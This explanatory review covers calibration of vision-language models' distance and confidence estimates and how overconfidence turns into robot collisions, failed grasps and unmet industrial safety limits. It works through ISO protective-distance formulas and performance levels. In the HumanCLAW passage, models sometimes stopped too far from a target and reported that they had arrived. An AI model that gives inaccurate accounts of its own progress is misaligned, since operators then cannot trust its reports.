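In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built FermiEval from a school science competition's estimation questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (reference answer 10¹³). For each of 500 questions, the models gave a lower and an upper power of ten at a stated confidence level. Across several small commercial models, the 99% intervals contained the reference answer only about 65% of the time.

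Asking for a higher confidence level made hardly any difference to coverage. GPT-4o-mini's intervals covered 63% of the answers at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Changing "90%" to "99%" in the prompt would therefore have given a robot builder almost no extra safety.

Epstein and colleagues explain this with what they call a perception tunnel. Suppose that the evidence available to the model amounts to a probability distribution F over possible answers. In each query, only a randomly placed stretch of F, containing a fixed share β of the probability, affects the interval. The model then reports the range that would be right if this stretch were the whole distribution. Its interval contains a share 1 − α of the stretch, and so

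coverage = (1 − α) · β

provided that F itself is right. With β = 0.65, the coverage would be about 58% at the 90% level, 62% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Coverage can never exceed β, however high a level the prompt demands. This fits the nearly flat results for GPT-4o-mini.

The account also implies a remedy. The stretch falls in a different place each time, so some intervals will reach far into the lower tail of F and others far into the upper tail. The software can query the model for the interval many times, then take the α/2 quantile of the lower ends and the 1 − α/2 quantile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that with enough queries this recovers the correct interval of F for any β.

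They assume that the tunnel exists, though. Coverage would also be flat if a model wrote ranges of a habitual width and took little account of the percentage in the prompt. And the remedy can only recover F. A randomly placed stretch should miss about equally often on each side, but for sidewalk widths the true value was below the interval at least six times as often as above it. This suggests that F is often in the wrong place for metric estimates, in which case asking again would not help.

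In FermiEval, intervals built from token probabilities had better coverage than the stated intervals. Epstein and colleagues read the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini gave to different whole numbers, and added up the most probable ones until they reached the target level. Coverage rose to 85% at the 90% level, 89% at 95% and 90% at 99%. However, at the 90% level the interval score was worse than for the stated intervals, 33.3 against 27.9. The other commercial services did not provide enough probabilities for the method to work. The method also relies on the answer being a single whole number, so an answer such as "0.80" would be harder to handle.

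FermiEval is good evidence that small language models give intervals that are too narrow. But it contains no images and its answers are powers of ten, so it provides little evidence on whether a large current model could give a sensible range for the width of a gap.

Two studies did ask models for intervals from images. In *Overconfidence is Key*, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) tested GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision on their own photographs of scenes in Japan that were hard to interpret or count. For a photograph of floating lanterns with 23 lamps, GPT-4V gave a 95% interval of 12 to 22 lamps and Gemini gave 15 to 19, so both intervals were too low. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro describe the intervals across six counting images as "almost random", and the same goes for answers given as a mean and a standard deviation.

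*Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) extended this to 13 counting questions, added Claude 3 Opus, and repeated the questions on images degraded by noise, blur and compression. The 95% intervals contained the true count less than 25% of the time in most conditions, including many with the original images. The models' best guesses were often close, but their intervals were usually too narrow to include the true count.

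So the counting models' intervals were centred in roughly the right place but too narrow, whereas those of the models in Seoul were also centred in the wrong place. The set has only thirteen questions, one of which has no correct answer, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. But coverage below 25% is much too far from 95% to be due to chance. A distance depends on an unknown scale and a count does not, so there is no obvious reason to expect stated distance intervals to be better.

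### Stated percentages and token probabilities

Expected calibration error is the usual measure for stated confidence. Researchers group the answers by confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. In the tests by Groot and Valdenegro-Toro, GPT-4V was right 51.2% of the time with an average confidence of 62.6%, and its calibration error was 11.3 points. Gemini Pro Vision was right 50.0% of the time with an average confidence of 88.4%, and its calibration error was 38.4 points.

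Poor images made this worse. When Borszukovszki and colleagues degraded the images, accuracy fell much more than confidence, and most confidence scores stayed between 80% and 100%. This is a concern for robots because their cameras often produce noisy images in poor light. GPT-4V had the best calibration of the three models and refused to answer more often on the harder questions.

Newer models do better on some text questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and two were better calibrated than the human tester, though newer models were not always better than older ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model was highly overconfident, but it tended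 to assign higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to settle.

If a model's confidence is too high overall but still higher for answers that are more likely to be right, a robot builder can measure how often answers at each confidence level are right and adjust the confidence to match. No such adjustment will separate good estimates from bad ones if the model ranks its answers poorly.

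In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026), a robot study that used images, the models' probability-based confidence scores seem only weakly related to whether their predictions were correct. With the shortest input histories, the correlation was about 0.2 for Qwen, close to zero for InternVL and between 0.08 and 0.24 for LLaVA. A correlation of 0.2 means that confidence accounts for only about 4% of the variation in correctness. The models predicted danger and did not estimate distances in metres.

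Another option is to prompt the model for a more cautious answer. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), which treats stated confidence and token probabilities as two separate signals, includes one prompt that tells the model to act as a humble expert and another that asks for a "confidence interval". This interval is a range of percentages for each multiple-choice option, not a range of distances. Training can also lower the calibration error, but *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that the confidence became no more closely tied to the model's reasoning.

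Relations are easier to check than distances, because two boxes drawn on an image are enough to check "left of" but not to tell whether a gap is 0.67 or 0.80 m wide. *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) combined token probabilities with the objects' positions in the image, and this was much better than the baseline methods at predicting when an answer such as "the dog is left of the person" was right.

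### When the picture hides or distorts the answer

A model could also show its uncertainty by declining to answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, tested this with SpatialUncertain, a set of questions about 240 computer-generated indoor scenes. The questions concern visibility, position, depth order or relative size, and none requires an answer in metres. Eight models chose their answers from a list that included "Cannot determine".

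In the first part, Zhang and colleagues placed a piece of furniture between the camera and an object until less than 5% of the object was visible, so questions about its position or size could not be answered from the image. In the second part, they chose two objects of the same kind, such as two paintings, and moved the camera towards one so that their sizes in the image were misleading. For example, the smaller painting might look larger. Such an image may still contain enough clues to work out the real sizes, so in this part they counted "Cannot determine" separately, as a cautious response.

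| Model | Correct when the answer was available | "Cannot determine" when the object was hidden | Misled by apparent size | "Cannot determine" when apparent size misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% | 63.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% | 61.1% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% | 68.4% | 6.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.9% | 8.3% | 65.7% | 0.8% |

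The first two columns cover the questions with furniture in the way, and the last two cover the misleading camera positions. GPT-5-mini almost always gave an answer, even when the object was out of sight. GPT-4o abstained far more often, but it was also the least accurate on answerable questions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models which abstain more are mostly more cautious overall. Abstentions still carry some information, since about 22% of the questions with furniture in the way were unanswerable, compared with 52.5% of those where GPT-5.4 chose "Cannot determine". But the model missed nearly four fifths of the unanswerable cases.

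Prompting the model to check first whether the object was visible and whether the viewpoint might be misleading produced a similar trade-off. GPT-5-mini recognised 30.4% of the unanswerable questions, up from 8.4%, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 66.2% to 54.7%.

The size errors also appear in real photographs. Zhang and colleagues collected 35 pairs of similar objects, with each pair photographed from two positions so that a different object looked larger each time. GPT-5-mini contradicted itself on 30 pairs and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 23. Whenever a model contradicted itself, it chose the object that looked larger in each photograph. The task was comparison, but the mistake is relevant to metric estimates too, because they depend on the object's real size.

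Extra information about depth did little to help. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the true distances to both objects for 209 of the misleading images. The model mostly moved towards "unsure", although the distances should have made the real sizes fairly easy to compare. An estimated depth map raised both the share of correct answers, from 25% to 33%, and the share of misled answers, from 57% to 65%. A second picture from a better position worked best, with 51% correct.

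A robot can often move to get such a picture, but it first has to recognise that it needs one. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to choose the most useful of five views, it picked the right one 70.9% of the time. In a second test, it had to answer correctly from the misleading view or decline and then choose the right alternative. It succeeded in 28.5% of cases, mostly because it answered straight away and got the sizes wrong.

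## How does an overconfident distance become a failed robot action?

A wrong distance causes trouble only when a planner converts it into a movement. If the interval around the estimate is too narrow, nothing prompts the planner to slow down, take another look or stop. Many systems pass the planner a single number with no interval.

### From a number to a movement

A robot that drives to an object needs distances to set waypoints, which are intermediate points on the way, and to choose where to stop. Robots also need distances to position an arm's gripper and to check whether their bodies fit between obstacles.

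*A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that robots following directions in words usually move. In the first, the model chooses from a few fixed movements, such as a forward step of set length, and must judge how many steps will fit in front of the sofa. In the second, it outputs a waypoint as a distance and a heading, and a separate controller drives there. In tests on a physical robot in ten scenes, a method that went straight from colour images to movements succeeded in 22% of attempts, down from 61% in simulation. A two-stage planning method succeeded in 51% of attempts on the robot, but the two methods differ in too many ways to credit its waypoints alone.

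*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) had nine vision-language models control a simulated human body. Every half second, the model receives a picture from the body's viewpoint and a short text record of its recent steps. It lists the visible objects with their approximate distances, decides what to do, and outputs a command, such as a walk with a displacement and a change of heading, which other software turns into motion. The walk command has no field for uncertainty about an object's distance, so any doubt about that distance is lost at this step.

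Thresholds and maps also discard the uncertainty in a distance estimate. A rule such as "stop within 0.2 m of the target" compares only the estimated distance with the threshold. A planning map marks the floor as free up to the chair's estimated position, usually with a safety margin, but a fixed margin is the same size whether the estimate is good or bad. The error also stays in the map, where it can affect later plans.

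Sometimes a model does put its doubt into words, and the robot has no use for it. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Agents Take Control*, gave general models a camera picture and four commands: forward, left, right and stop. They examined one run of Claude Opus 5.5 on 100 simulated routes, of which 18 failed. All 18 ended because the model issued the stop command, between 3 and 34 m from the goal. In 15 of them, its closing message stated that it could not confirm that it had arrived. A stop command means the same thing with or without such a remark. (This count covers only failures, so it does not tell how often successful runs ended with the same doubts.)

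### The risk at the gap

The robot in the running example needs 0.70 m of free width. This calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose that the model now estimates the gap at 0.90 m and reports a standard deviation of 0.05 m, and that errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The chance that the gap is too narrow is then

P(width < 0.70) = Φ((0.70 − m) / s)

where m is the expected true width, s is the standard deviation, and Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations from its centre. With m = 0.90 and s = 0.05, the required width lies four standard deviations below the centre, and the chance is about 3 in 100,000. Almost any planner would enter.

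Now suppose tape measurements showed that such estimates are 0.10 m too wide on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20 m around that average. The expected true width is then 0.80 m, only half a standard deviation above the required width. The chance that the gap is too narrow is about 31%, nearly 10,000 times the claimed risk.

| Error assumed | Expected true width | Standard deviation | Chance that the gap is too narrow |
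|---|---|---|---|
| As the model claims | 0.90 m | 0.05 m | 0.003% |
| Estimates 0.10 m too wide | 0.80 m | 0.05 m | 2.3% |
| Estimates scatter more | 0.90 m | 0.20 m | 16% |
| Both | 0.80 m | 0.20 m | 31% |

In this example, the extra scatter adds more risk than the bias. If the claim were right, a robot that passed ten such gaps a day would, on average, meet one that is too narrow every eight or nine years, but it would actually meet about three a day.

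The invented errors are close to those that Lieu and colleagues measured on sidewalks in Seoul. An overestimate of 0.10 m is 12.5% of the expected width, and GPT-5.2's median overestimate in Seoul was about 13% of the average width. The example is somewhat more overconfident than the four models tested there. The 90% interval implied by its claim, 0.82 to 0.98 m, would contain the true width in about 28% of cases, compared with 37% to 46% for those models.

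### Braking, and why too far is worse than too near

A robot driving towards an obstacle can avoid it by braking only if

d ≥ v · t + v² / (2a)

where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. The first term is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the distance it needs to brake to a halt.

A planner can use this inequality to choose the highest speed from which the robot could still stop in time. For example, if the reaction time is 0.5 s and the deceleration is 1 m/s² (again, invented values), the planner allows 1.30 m/s when the model puts a chair at 1.5 m. If the chair is really at 1.2 m, the robot hits it at 0.77 m/s, more than half its original speed. If the model makes the same 30 cm error in the other direction, putting the chair at 1.2 m when it is at 1.5 m, the planner allows 1.13 m/s, so the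 robot drives a little slower than it could have and stops 0.30 m short of the chair.

In *Vision and Learning for Deliberative Monocular Cluttered Flight*, Dey, Shankar and colleagues (2014) considered a drone flying through a forest with one forward camera. The drone crashes if its software overestimates the distance to a nearby tree, while an underestimate makes it dodge unnecessarily and waste some movement. They noted that systems for estimating depth from one camera usually train on error measures that penalise both mistakes equally, partly because the right unequal penalty is hard to write down.

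A gap estimate is dangerous when it is too wide, as most were in Seoul. A grasp can fail if the distance estimate is wrong in either direction, because the gripper closes on air if the estimate is too short and may push into the object if it is too long.

Reaction time also includes the wait for the model's answer. In the simulated routes by Zhou and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 took a median of 66 seconds and 25 calls per route, or roughly 2.6 seconds per call. Their robot waited for each answer before it moved. A robot that kept driving at 0.5 m/s would cover about 1.3 m before it could react to the picture, so even a distance that was exact when the picture was taken would be out of date.

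A scale error grows in proportion to distance, so faster robots, which need warning from further away, also face larger errors in metres. A 25% overestimate adds 0.3 m at a distance of 1.2 m, but 1.5 m at 6 m.

### Failures that researchers have observed

The most direct evidence that poor distance estimates lead to bad decisions comes from *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026). They simulated 2,940 indoor episodes with a robot and a person, and drew 450 short clips for each of two tasks. In the first, a model had to classify the clip as safe, a collision with furniture or walls, or a collision with the person. In the second, it had to warn of a collision before contact. The score was macro-F1, which averages over the three classes and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

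The best of three models scored 56% on the first task and 51% on the second. A human expert who saw every camera view scored 74% and 75%. On average, the models recognised about 21% of collisions with furniture and walls and 39% of collisions with the person. They often described the wall correctly but failed to relate it to the robot's body. Depth images did not reliably help.

Wang and colleagues then tested GPT-5.5 on recordings of a real robot moving among people, in which motion capture had measured the true positions. The model had to separate safe clips from those in which the person and the robot came within 1.0 m of each other. On 49 of the 50 clips in each task, its answer followed from its own estimates of the distance and of whether it was shrinking. But those estimates were poor, correlating with motion capture at only 0.24 on the first task and 0.44 on the second. The model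 was right on 52% of clips in the first task, which is no better than chance, and 66% in the second. Better reasoning alone would not have fixed this, because the model was already reasoning soundly from wrong estimates.

GPT-5.5 also raised a false alarm on 10 of the 12 clips in which the person was close but safe. Such alarms waste time but do not reduce safety. The set is small, and the camera was on a person's head, not on the robot.

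In *HumanCLAW*, a simulated body had to find an object in a house, walk to it and, if it was a bed, couch or toilet, sit on it. Across 1,218 episodes in 41 houses, the best model, Gemini 3.1, completed 16.8% of the sitting tasks. The nine models together found the object in 5,473 episodes but then failed to stop within 0.2 m of it in 3,706 (68%). In 30% of these failures, the model stopped too far away and reported that it had arrived. In another 20%, it was close enough but never stopped. In 14%, the body was stuck against an obstacle while the model kept ordering forward steps.

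The body walked 97% of the commanded distance on average, so the movement software was not to blame. Most of the failures were not near misses either. When Siyao and colleagues counted any stop within 1 m as a success, Gemini 3.1's success rate rose only from 42% to 53%, and GPT-5.5's from 14% to 16%. Their analysis assigns causes from where the body ended up, so it does not show which distance the model had written down before each stop. An extra prompt that checked each command before execution raised the arrival rate from 2% to 27% in 100 episodes with Gemma-4-31B.

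In *HumanCLAW*, legs or feet touched something other than the ground in 28% to 45% of steps, and the head did so in under 7%. The models received no contact signal, so they could detect a collision only from the next image.

Zhou and colleagues saw a related problem on a real four-legged robot controlled by Claude Fable 5. They ran 31 trials of their own design, six of them at doorways. Three of the six succeeded, two failed, and a hardware fault ended one. The camera is at the front, so the picture can show open space while the rear of the robot is still in the doorway. If the model then turns the robot, the rear gets wedged. An accurate doorway width would not prevent this, because the model also needs the length of the body behind the camera. The robot's software also reported the movement the model had requested, not the one the robot had made, so an incomplete turn could leave the model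 working with the wrong heading. Six hand-picked trials are not enough to estimate how often this would happen in a home.

In *Embodied Tree of Thoughts*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o plan tabletop tasks for a robot arm, and 71 of 80 real trials succeeded. They attribute four of the nine failures (44%) to wrong depth. In one case, bad depth values misplaced the planned grip on a tennis ball, and the gripper missed.

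The depth in these trials came from a depth camera rather than the vision-language model, so the trials are evidence of how a wrong distance affects a grasp but don't measure how often a vision-language model gives one. They also show that sensor readings need uncertainty estimates, because the program that computed the grip used the corrupted values as if they were right.

**Household chores.** Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, asked eight robotics experts to review 500 recordings of simulated chores, ten for each of 50 tasks. The model controlling the robot had won a 2025 competition and converts images and instructions directly into motor commands. Failed grasps occurred in more tasks than any other error, mostly because an object such as a flat book had no clear place to grip. Wrong judgments of depth and position were also common.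 Collisions were frequent, and nearly always with things the robot was not handling, such as the table where it was about to put a plate.

The competition's score doesn't capture much of this because it depends only on where the objects end up. A robot that drops an appliance and then puts it in the cabinet gets full credit. The system also never produces a distance in words, so there is nothing to attach an interval to. Whatever the model has learned about distance is implicit in its motor commands.

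### Inaccurate or overconfident?

These failures show that wrong judgments of distance and position lead to bad actions, but not that overconfidence was the cause. A planner that receives a poor estimate with a suitably wide interval can slow down or take another look. A very accurate estimate will rarely cause a collision, even if its interval is too narrow. To isolate the effect of calibration, an experiment must change only the uncertainty while keeping the planner and estimates the same. Nobody seems to have done this with a vision-language model's distance estimates.

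The closest experiment with a vision-language model concerns a different quantity. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *HINT-VLM*, built a planner for a humanoid robot that can either push an obstacle aside or walk around it. Qwen3.5-9B looks at the object and gives a probability that the robot can move it. The planner then calculates the expected cost of trying:

cost = (cost of reaching the object) + p · (cost to the goal if the push works) + (1 − p) · (cost of turning back and going round)

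In an invented example, a robot takes 5 s to reach an object. The rest of the route takes 5 s if its push succeeds and 25 s if it fails, and going around the object takes 20 s. If the probability of success p is 0.90, attempting the push takes an expected 12 s, so the robot pushes. If p is 0.33, the attempt takes an expected 23 s or so, and the robot goes around. A robot that uses 0.90 when the correct value is 0.33 therefore chooses the wrong route, even if everything else is right.

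Yoon and colleagues corrected the model's probabilities with a statistical model trained on about 20,000 simulated pushes by the same robot controller. They then ran the same planner with the raw and the corrected probabilities, 44 times in each of three simulated environments.

| Environment | Probabilities | Reached the goal | Successful pushes | Average time of the slowest 10% of successful runs |
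|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | Raw | 41 of 44 | 84% | 30.4 s |
| Garden | Corrected | 42 of 44 | 91% | 20.0 s |
| Construction site | Raw | 43 of 44 | 90% | 25.2 s |
| Construction site | Corrected | 43 of 44 | 100% | 24.9 s |
| Park | Raw | 41 of 44 | None reported | 19.7 s |
| Park | Corrected | 44 of 44 | None reported | 19.0 s |

The robot reached the goal about as often with either set of probabilities. The difference was one to three runs in 44, which could easily be chance. The clearest gain was in the slowest garden runs, but there were only about four of these for each version.

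On a real robot, the raw model gave three movable objects an average probability of 0.33, and the corrected model gave them 0.90. Both versions reached the goal in all eight trials, but the raw model's probabilities were too low, which led the robot to take detours. It walked 16.7 m on average with the raw model and 10.3 m with the corrected one, so the detours also took more time.

In simulation, the raw probabilities scored worse than always answering 50%. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and what happened (1 or 0), was 0.276, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50% and 0.219 for the corrected probabilities. But the correction also made the model better at ranking objects by how easily they move, so the experiment does not separate the effects of better calibration and better information.

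### Planning with a calibrated uncertainty

A planner can use an uncertainty by limiting the probability of a collision. Planners of this kind are called chance-constrained. The rule is

P(clearance < required clearance) ≤ ε

where ε is the largest risk that the designer accepts. If errors follow a normal distribution, the rule becomes a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty:

estimate − average overestimate ≥ required width + z · s

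where z depends on ε and is 2.33 for a risk of 1%.

In the gap example, the claimed standard deviation of 0.05 m means the robot needs an estimate of at least 0.70 + 2.33 × 0.05 = 0.82 m to enter, so it enters when the estimate is 0.90 m. With the true errors, it would need at least 0.70 + 0.10 + 2.33 × 0.20 = 1.27 m and would stay out. If the planner receives only an interval, it can use the lower end as the width. For a calibrated 98% interval that misses equally often on both sides, the gap is narrower than the lower end in 1% of cases.

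Under this rule, a robot with calibrated but imprecise distance estimates would still not enter most ordinary gaps between furniture. It would need better estimates or new measurements to go through. The 1% figure is only an illustration, and a designer would want a much smaller risk near a person than near a chair.

Dey and colleagues used a simple version of this idea in 2014. They estimated depth with a regression on hand-designed image features such as texture and edges. They then compared these estimates with measurements on 1,500 images and recorded, for each estimated distance, the average error when the estimate was too long and when it was too short. During flight, the drone used these averages to make two corrected versions of the scene in addition to the original estimate, and chose the path with the lowest average collision score across all three. It avoided 96.6% of trees with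 three versions and 92.5% with only the original estimate, over about 1 km of forest each. Using three versions therefore cut the share of trees it failed to avoid by more than half, though in only one series of flights.

A risk-aware planner weighs collision risk against its other objectives, so it does not need a fixed limit. *MonoMPC* (Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a wheeled robot that navigates with a single colour camera. Depth Anything V2, a network that only estimates depth, produces a rough set of obstacle points. A smaller network takes these points and a candidate series of steering commands, and outputs a mean and a variance for the smallest clearance along that path. The planner samples clearances from this distribution, calculates how far each falls short of the robot's radius, and favours paths whose shortfalls are close to zero. The smaller network learned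 from clearances measured with LiDAR, so its variance reflects how wrong the depth estimates were during training.

In 60 runs among cardboard boxes, Sharma and colleagues compared the risk-aware robot with one using a standard navigation program that treated the estimated points as real obstacles. The risk-aware robot collided in 6.6% of runs and never got stuck. With a speed limit of 0.5 m/s, the robot using the standard program collided in 25% of runs and got stuck in 52%. With a limit of 1 m/s, it collided in 48% and got stuck in 48%.

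They also changed how the smaller network learned its variance, and this is probably the closest anyone has come to testing the effect of uncertainty on its own. The same planner ran with three versions of the network:

| Predicted variance | Runs with a collision | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to separate safe paths from collisions | 6.6% | 0.32 m/s |
| Wider, from ordinary training | 28.3% | 0.35 m/s |
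| Close to zero | 41.5% | 0.52 m/s |

The overconfident version, which had almost no variance, drove fastest and collided most. Excessive variance also caused collisions. Sharma and colleagues explain that free space then looked risky too, and the planner often found no acceptable path.

The first two versions predicted similar average clearances, so the difference between them comes mainly from the variance, but not entirely, because the best version also learned one setting of the risk measure. All three began with a dedicated depth network in a room full of boxes, so the effect may be larger or smaller for a vision-language model that answers in words.

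## How certain must a distance be before a robot may act on it?

The required certainty depends on what happens if the distance is wrong. If a robot relies on the distance to avoid injuring people, the safety standards for most industrial robots require fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. If an error would only make the task fail, no standard sets a figure, and a 90% interval may be good enough.

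### The protective distance

Industrial robots that share a space with people often use speed and separation monitoring, which slows the robot as a person approaches and stops it before they could touch. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical work cell, where a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot runs at full speed when both are clear, slows in proportion to the person's distance inside the warning field, and stops when someone enters the protective field.

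The size of the protective field comes from a formula that ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, set out in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 in 2016. ISO (2025) then published a new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the editions and found that the formula now stands in a binding annex of Part 2. The protective distance is

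S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table explains each term and works through an invented example twice, once with a position uncertainty of 0.05 m and once with 1.0 m. In the example, a robot arm moves at 0.5 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and then takes 0.3 s to stop. A person walks at 1.6 m/s, the default when the system does not measure their speed.

| Term | What it allows for | Uncertainty 0.05 m | Uncertainty 1.0 m |
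|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person walking while the robot reacts and stops (1.6 × 0.4) | 0.64 m | 0.64 m |
| S_r | The robot moving before it starts to brake (0.5 × 0.1) | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| S_s | The robot's braking distance (0.5 × 0.3 / 2) | 0.08 m | 0.08 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it | 0.13 m | 0.13 m |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | 0.05 m | 1.00 m |
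| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's own position | under 1 mm | under 1 mm |
| S_p | Protective distance | 0.95 m | 1.90 m |

C follows the rule for light curtains in a related standard, ISO 13855. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) quotes the rule as C = 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain detects. For d = 30 mm, C is 128 mm.

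The total of 0.95 m is realistic for a good sensor. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) used cameras to track people around a small arm at the same speed and arrived at about 0.8 m.

### What the extra metre does to a work cell

Doubling the distance quadruples the floor area that people must keep clear around a moving point, from about 2.8 to 11.3 m². The effect on speed is worse. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) rearranges the formula to give the highest speed at which the robot may move towards a person at distance S:

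v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T_r)² + 2a·(S − C′)) − a·T_r − v_h

Here v_h is the person's speed, a is the robot's deceleration, T_r is its reaction time, and C′ is the sum of the intrusion allowance and the position uncertainty. Suppose someone works at a bench 1.2 m from the arm. With an uncertainty of 0.05 m, the arm may move at up to 0.68 m/s. With an uncertainty of 1.0 m, it may not move towards the person until they are more than 1.29 m away, so it would stand still while they worked there.

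The figure of 1.0 m is plausible for a vision-language model. In Seoul, Lieu and colleagues had to extend the best model's intervals about that far on either side to cover 90% of the sidewalk widths. The distance to a person may be easier or harder to estimate than a sidewalk's width, but a safety system would need far more than 90% coverage.

Better robot hardware does not reduce the term for uncertainty in the person's position. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) describes an arm that moves at 5 m/s, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops within 50 mm. Its protective distance is 0.236 m before the allowances for intrusion and the person's position. One metre of position uncertainty would make that distance more than five times as long.

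Slow model responses also increase the distance a robot must keep from people. A vision-language model that takes 2.6 s per call, about what Zhou and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 5.5, adds more than 4 m, because a person can walk that far before the robot reacts. If the robot makes one decision every ten seconds, a person could walk 16 m between decisions.

With legged robots, the other terms are uncertain too. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. Engineers therefore have to use the longest stopping time they have measured. The robot may also be walking towards the person, in which case their speeds add up.

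*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), a study of robots that use a vision-language model, found that setting Z_d from the model's own confidence, with a smaller margin when the model is surer, would give the smallest margin to the closest and most safety-critical class of object. Detection confidence accounted for only 9% of the variation in the system's risk score, compared with 37% for the distance to the nearest obstacle. The system had no usable confidence value for 89 detections and treated them as cases of maximum uncertainty, since discarding them would have removed real obstacles.

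### Performance levels

The protective distance protects people only if the system that measures it and stops the robot works when needed. ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of such systems in performance levels from a to e, each with a limit on the average rate of dangerous failures, which are failures that leave the machine without its protection. According to *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), the choice of level depends on factors including how severe an injury could be, how long people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they could avoid the harm.

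| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Average time between failures at that rate, in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 years |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 11 years |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 38 years |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 years |
| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,140 years |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 divides robots into two classes, as Hartmann and colleagues explain. Class I robots have moving parts of at most 10 kg, exert at most 50 newtons and move at no more than 0.25 m/s. Their safety functions need level b. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is in Class II, and its safety functions need level d. The arm in the example is in Class II because of its speed.

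Some sensors on the market reach level d. A certificate for a 3D ultrasonic sensor from Sonair (2026) lists an average of 1.5 dangerous failures per ten million hours, which matches the rate of dangerous component faults that the sensor's own diagnostics would miss.

These figures mostly describe component failures. A vision-language model can overestimate a distance even when every component works, and the fault rate does not include such errors. The limits still show how often the protection is allowed to fail for any reason, so they are a fair standard for judging a model's errors.

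### From coverage to misses per hour

A robot that uses a calibrated 90% interval for one decision every ten seconds makes 360 decisions an hour. In about 36 of them, the true distance lies outside the interval.

Most of these misses would be harmless. If the planner uses the lower end of the interval as the distance to a person, a miss can be dangerous only when the person is closer than that. If the misses divide evenly between the two ends, 18 an hour are on the dangerous side. Only those that occur when someone is near enough that the robot must slow or stop can put anyone at risk. If that is true of one decision in 100, the robot has 0.18 dangerous misses an hour, or about one every five and a half hours. That rate is 180,000 times the limit for level d.

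| Assumption | Misses per hour |
|---|---|
| All misses of a calibrated 90% interval | 36 |
| Person closer than the lower end | 18 |
| Person also near enough to matter (1 decision in 100) | 0.18 |
| Limit for performance level d | 0.000001 |

At 3.6 critical decisions an hour, the chance of a dangerous miss in each decision would have to be below about 3 in 10 million to meet the limit. Checking a rate that low would take millions of measured examples, so the size of the calibration set matters a great deal for the remedies. Choosing a 99% interval reduces dangerous misses only tenfold.

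Some of the misses would cause no harm, because the person steps aside or the margin in the protective distance absorbs the error. A miss of one centimetre is also much less serious than a miss of one metre, though both are counted the same. These factors might reduce the risk ten or a hundred times, but they could not reduce it by a factor of 180,000.

The calculation also assumes calibrated intervals. In Seoul, the true width was below GPT-5.2's nominal 90% interval in half the cases. At that rate, 180 of the 360 decisions would be wrong on the dangerous side. Misses are also not spread evenly over time. A robot that repeats a self-consistent error might work all morning without a miss and then misjudge every distance in one room.

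### Standards for sensors that judge what they see

The International Electrotechnical Commission's technical specification IEC TS 62998-1 (IEC, 2019) covers the difference between a sensor that breaks and one that works but gives a wrong answer. It applies to safety sensors that have no suitable standard, and addresses whether a sensor can detect the people it is meant to protect under expected conditions, such as rain, dust or sunlight. In public places, the sensor may also need to detect wheelchairs, walking sticks and infusion stands.

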